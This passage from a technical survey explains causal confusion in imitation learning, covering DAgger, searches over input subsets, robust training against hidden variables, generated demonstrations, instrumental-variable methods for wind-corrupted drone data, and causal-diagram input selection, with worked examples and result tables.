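When two inputs always agree in the demonstrations, a change to the loss can favour one of them, but developers must know which one to favour. A new demonstration in which the inputs disagree, such as one with the lamp and the target on opposite sides, can show which one should guide the action, even if nobody suspected the lamp. Rebalancing existing demonstrations, as CUPID does, works only if the inputs already disagree in some of them. Otherwise, developers need new data or reliable knowledge of what caused what in the old data.

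### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger (dataset aggregation) finds cases missing from the training data by letting the learner act. In each round, the policy runs, the expert gives the right action for every situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset.

The 1,000-step driving example shows why having an expert label the policy's own rollouts corrects copying, and why one round isn't enough. The policy receives its last action and a reading of the road that is right 95% of the time. In the demonstrations, when the last action was to brake but the reading indicated accelerating, the driver kept braking at about 24.5 steps and switched to accelerating at about 9.5, so copying is the better rule. The copying policy then brakes through its whole first rollout, and the expert labels about half of those steps "accelerate". For the same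 combination of last action and reading, the rollout adds about 475 steps where the reading was right and 25 where it was wrong, which brings the totals to about 485 to 50 in favour of following the reading.

The retrained policy can start moving, but it still copies its previous action after accelerating, because the first rollout contained no accelerating. In the second rollout it soon gets stuck accelerating, and the expert labels the red lights "brake". After another round of training, the policy responds to the road whether it has just braked or accelerated. By then the expert has supplied 2,000 labels, and the car has driven through nearly every red light in the second rollout.

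Real tasks can need far more labels. De Haan and colleagues ran DAgger on their control tasks with the previous action among the inputs. DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a clone that never received that input. They also point out that a human driver may be unable to safely demonstrate the right response to a dangerous situation.

In reinforcement learning, replay, exploration and sticky actions also widen the range of training data, without an expert.

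### Searching for the inputs that matter

De Haan and colleagues proposed a search that needs fewer queries. They assumed that the expert's action depends on some subset of the n inputs. A vector G represents each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets, with a 1 for every input in the subset and a 0 for every other input.

The first stage trains one network to act on any subset:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each input in X by its entry in G. Training draws a new G at random each time, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever inputs remain. Dropout trains in much the same way, but a policy trained with dropout uses every input once training ends.

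The second stage chooses a subset of the inputs by trial in the environment. Each input has a weight that starts at zero, and w is the list of these weights.

1. Draw a subset with probability proportional to exp(w · G), so that inputs with high weights are more likely to stay.
2. Run π_G for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Refit w by linear regression on all the results so far.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the inputs with positive weights.

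The regression makes the search practical because it estimates n weights instead of 2ⁿ separate scores.

If an expert is available, queries can replace the trials. The program runs a mixture of the policies and scores each state by how much they disagree:

D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X)).

Here π_mix is the mixture, and KL measures how much two action distributions differ. The expert labels only the states with the highest scores, and the search then favors subsets whose policies match those labels.

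On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes recovered most of the reward lost to the planted input. GAIL, which trains a policy until its rollouts resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The version that queries the expert also beat DAgger, with up to about 18 queries on MountainCar and 140 on Hopper, but reached lower final rewards than the trial version. Querying didn't work on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert predicts reward imperfectly.

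The Atari search used 1,000 trial episodes per game. All the scores below come from policies that received a compressed version of the screen.

| Game | No planted action | Planted action | Planted action, dropout | Planted action, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.3 | −4.0 | −8.3 | 11.6 |
| Enduro | 36.7 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| UpNDown | 54.5 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 66.3 |

The compression was necessary because the search needs inputs that it can keep or drop separately, and a single pixel may show the ball at one moment and the background at the next. A second network reduced each screen to 30 numbers, with a training objective that encouraged each number to describe a different factor. If one number mixes the ball with the planted symbol, the search can't drop the symbol without also dropping the ball. Even without the planted action, compression lowered the score in UpNDown from 80.9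 to 54.5.

The trials must also break the misleading correlation. If the shortcut is copying the previous action, any rollout does this, because the previous actions are now the policy's own instead of the expert's. But if the lamp stays beside the target in every trial, a policy that uses only the lamp as input gets as much reward as one that uses only the target.

### The same search on a robot's image features

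Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the trial-based search to a robot policy called ACT (Action Chunking Transformer). A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it from one gripper to the other. Six other cubes lay in fixed places in every demonstration but were removed for the test. Ordinary ACT succeeded 89% of the time with the six cubes present, and the version with the search succeeded 96% of the time.

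| Policy | Success with the six cubes removed (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ACT | 23 |
| Trained on random subsets, uses every feature | 2 |
| Trained on random subsets, uses a random subset | 48 |
| Trained on random subsets, uses the subset from the search | 82 |
| Ordinary ACT, demonstrations with varied extra cubes | 34 to 91 |

The result in the last row depends on how the new demonstrations varied. When they had one to six extra cubes, in equal proportions, the success rate reached 91%, higher than with the search. When every demonstration had six cubes, in changing colours and positions, it was only 34%. New demonstrations helped most when they were close to the test conditions.

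Chen and colleagues argue that the search doesn't need separable inputs. They prove that the action is still a well-defined function of its causes when the image features influence one another, but this doesn't guarantee that a search can find those causes. The image has 153,600 features, and a regression on fewer episodes than that can't determine a separate weight for each one. The jump from 48% to 82% shows that the search found a useful subset of features, but this may not be the true set of causes.

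Trials with the six cubes in place would reveal little about reliance on them, but removing the cubes would give the search access to the test conditions.

### Training against a different hidden cause

A simulator can also supply unusual combinations of inputs. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car that usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on things the car doesn't observe, such as human activity, but brightness doesn't cause traffic. An agent that has learned to associate the two may fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

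In their model, a hidden variable c with distribution Pᶜ affects each part of the next state, and the agent maximises its return under the least favourable distribution near Pᶜ:

max over π of min over P within distance σ of Pᶜ of E[return | π, P].

Suppose one policy judges traffic by brightness and earns a reward of 10 when the usual link between brightness and traffic holds, but 2 when it is reversed. Another policy counts cars and earns 9 either way. If the link holds 95% of the time in training, the first policy averages 9.6, so ordinary training selects it. If the designer allows for the link holding as little as 80% of the time, the first policy's worst-case average falls to 8.4, so robust training selects the second. The two policies score equally at 87.5%, so a designer who allowed only for a fall to 90% would still get the shortcut.

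Older robust methods allow the whole next state to vary in any direction. If the allowed variation is small, it may leave out busy roads at night, and if it is large, the agent guards against states that could never occur. Changing the hidden variable instead alters brightness and traffic in ways that the environment permits. Ding and colleagues prove that, for episodes of T steps with rewards between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which the older approach earns at least T/8 less in the worst case, however much variation it allows. They don't show that such tasks are common.

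The practical algorithm outperformed every baseline on eight driving and manipulation tasks. The theory assumes that the hidden variable doesn't affect the reward directly. The method also requires a way to generate states under other values of that variable, and it doesn't protect against correlations that the generated states leave intact.

### Mixing real and generated demonstrations

A generative model can change the background in a robot's training videos while keeping the movement. Tong and colleagues edit the first frame of a demonstration, for example by changing the lighting, and a video model then regenerates the remaining frames for every camera. The model follows the outlines in the original video, so the recorded actions should still match the new one.

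Generated demonstrations add diversity but can lose fidelity. If the model distorts a gripper or the edge of a cloth, the recorded action no longer matches the picture. Tong and colleagues therefore look for the mixture of original and generated demonstrations that works best in new scenes without losing more than a set amount of performance in familiar ones. Testing every mixture would take too much training, so they use a measure computed before the policy is trained. They pass the images through a pretrained network, find the direction in which the features vary most, and divide the absolute mean along that direction by the standard deviation.

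The table shows this ratio and the error in π0's predicted actions for a cloth-folding task.

| Real to generated data | Feature ratio | Error, familiar scenes | Error, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0.142 | 0.0021 | 0.0700 |
| 1:1 | 0.217 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 |
| 1:2 | 0.164 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 |
| 1:3 | 0.010 | 0.0037 | 0.0242 |
| 1:4 | 0.059 | 0.0037 | 0.0015 |
| 1:5 | 0.145 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 |

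Adding an equal amount of generated data cut the error in new scenes by a factor of 70 but raised the error in familiar scenes by about 70%. The feature ratio correctly indicated that the 1:3 mixture was bad. It is less reliable for ranking the other mixtures, since 1:4 had a much lower feature ratio than 1:5 but smaller errors. The recovery at 1:4 is also hard to explain if the problem is simply that too much generated data outweighs the real data.

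These errors were measured on recorded video, which only weakly predicts how a policy performs in rollouts, but trials on a real two-armed robot support the main result. With a new background, π0's success at picking up a toy rose from 5% to 85%, and Diffusion Policy's rose from 0% to 85%. In familiar scenes, π0 improved from 40% to 70% and Diffusion Policy from 55% to 70%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The baseline policies were trained only on real data, so the gains show that adding generated demonstrations helps, but not whether choosing the mixture by the feature ratio does.

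### When wind corrupts the demonstrations

Causal knowledge can sometimes replace new data. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) note in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that we can use recordings to answer some questions about interventions if we also know enough about how the environment produced the recordings.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, apply this idea to a drone pilot flying in persistent wind. Suppose s is the drone's distance to the right of its intended path and a is its next sideways movement. The pilot tries to correct half of the distance at each step, but each gust u affects two successive movements:

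a_t = −0.5·s_t + u_t + u_{t−1}, and s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t.

The gust u_{t−1} that pushed the drone to its present position is still pushing it the same way. A drone on the right therefore tends to be blown further right, which makes the pilot's correction look weaker than it was. If the gusts are independent with variance 1, then s_t has variance 4 and its covariance with a_t is −1. Behavioural cloning fits a slope of −1/4, half the pilot's correction, no matter how much data it has. When the clone flies in the same wind, its position has variance 8 instead of 4.

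The remedy is an instrumental variable, a third variable that shifts the input without sharing its noise. Here the previous position s_{t−1} works, because it meets three conditions:

- It is independent of the gusts that affect a_t.
- It influences a_t only through s_t.
- It is correlated with s_t.

The slope is then the covariance of s_{t−1} with a_t divided by the covariance of s_{t−1} with s_t. This gives −1.5/3 = −0.5, the pilot's true correction.

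For nonlinear policies, Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms. DoubIL draws fresh versions of s_t given s_{t−1}, from a simulator or a learned model, and fits the policy to those. ResiduIL needs only the recordings and trains the policy π against a second function g:

min over π and max over g of E[2(a_t − π(s_t))·g(s_{t−1}) − g(s_{t−1})²].

Training fits the function g to detect any pattern in the policy's errors that the earlier state predicts, and adjusts the policy until none remains. Swamy reports that both methods matched the expert's performance on simulated control tasks, while behavioural cloning performed worse.

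The method depends on knowing how long the noise lasts. If each gust affected three movements instead of two, s_{t−1} would share a gust with a_t. Cloning would then estimate a correction of −0.16, and using s_{t−1} as the instrument would give −0.34. Using s_{t−2} instead would restore the estimate to −0.5. The noise must also add to the intended action. Otherwise, the data generally give only upper and lower limits on the expert's response.

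DAgger would avoid the problem by asking the pilot for the intended action, which the wind doesn't affect. Instrumental-variable methods recover the intended action without asking the pilot, but only in states the demonstrations cover, so they can't supply missing histories. They also don't address the planted-action experiments, where Swamy and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that there was no hidden confounder.

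### Hidden causes of two kinds

A pilot may also turn to avoid a no-fly zone that is missing from the learner's inputs. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate such information, which only the expert has, from noise such as wind, which neither the expert nor the learner observes. The learner should infer the first from its history and filter out the second. Their method trains a policy π on the history h so that

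E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0,

where k is the number of steps after which the noise no longer matters. The history from k steps ago is the instrument.

The user has to supply k or an upper limit on it, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally can't verify the choice. If k is too small, the instrument still shares noise with the action. They also prove that estimation gets harder as k grows, so choosing a very large k isn't safe either. Even with the right k, the learned policy still falls short of the expert if the history doesn't reveal what the expert knew.

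Noisy sensors call for a different method. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, describe a driver who adjusts to the grip of the road while the learner receives only rough signs of it, such as wheel slip. Those signs may mean something different in another car. Their method uses them during training to estimate what the driver would do in each observed state s, averaged over levels of grip:

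π(s) = the action a with the highest P(a | do(s)).

The finished policy doesn't use the unreliable sensor, so recalibrating that sensor can't affect its actions. But the policy can't respond to grip, and it may choose badly on ice if most demonstrations took place on dry roads. It also needs new estimates if the typical level of grip changes.

### Choosing inputs from a causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* gives an algorithm that chooses a policy's inputs from such a diagram. To check the inputs for an action, the method keeps the arrows into that action, removes those out of it, and has later actions follow the learner's policy. An input set is valid if, given those inputs, no remaining path links the action to the final reward. An action that can't affect the reward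 needs no inputs.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, March 2026) extended this to long tasks. In its main example, a four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way its body is facing, while the learner has a compass that responds to both the body's direction and the wind. The compass helps predict the expert's turns but doesn't affect the robot's movement or the reward. The criterion excludes the compass because using it as an input connects the expert's action to the wind, and through the wind to the reward.

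The full diagram for a 1,000-step episode is too large to search. Tagor and colleagues assume that no arrow spans more than k steps and that the same pattern repeats at every step, so they can solve a diagram of k + 1 steps and reuse the solution throughout the episode.

They tested the result in a different wind from the one in the demonstrations. They also ran a similar test in which a humanoid's vibration sensor picked up earth tremors. The table gives success rates. SQIL and IQ-Learn are imitation methods that also interact with the environment, without access to its reward.

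| Task | Expert (%) | Cloning, all inputs (%) | Cloning, selected inputs (%) | SQIL, selected inputs (%) | IQ-Learn, selected inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

When given all inputs, SQIL and IQ-Learn never succeeded in the ant mazes. With the right inputs, behavioral cloning reached 77.9% in the medium maze without new data. In longer mazes it drifted off the demonstrated path, and practice in the environment helped in most cases. The last row is weak evidence about any method because even the expert rarely succeeded.

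These tests are a favourable case for the criterion, since anyone who knew that the wind disturbs the compass could have removed it by hand. A formal rule is more useful when many variables interact and the right choice isn't obvious. The guarantee of exact imitation doesn't hold in these tests, because the expert's actions depended on a body direction that the learner couldn't observe, but the selected inputs gave a good approximation.

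The method requires a correct diagram. If the diagram omits an arrow from a hidden cause to the action, the algorithm may approve an input that misleads the policy. A hidden goal that lasts the whole episode, or dynamics that change slowly, would violate the assumption that influences are short-lived. Tests under the original conditions wouldn't reveal either mistake. When the wind stayed as it was in the demonstrations, the methods that used the compass performed about as well as those that didn't, and sometimes better.
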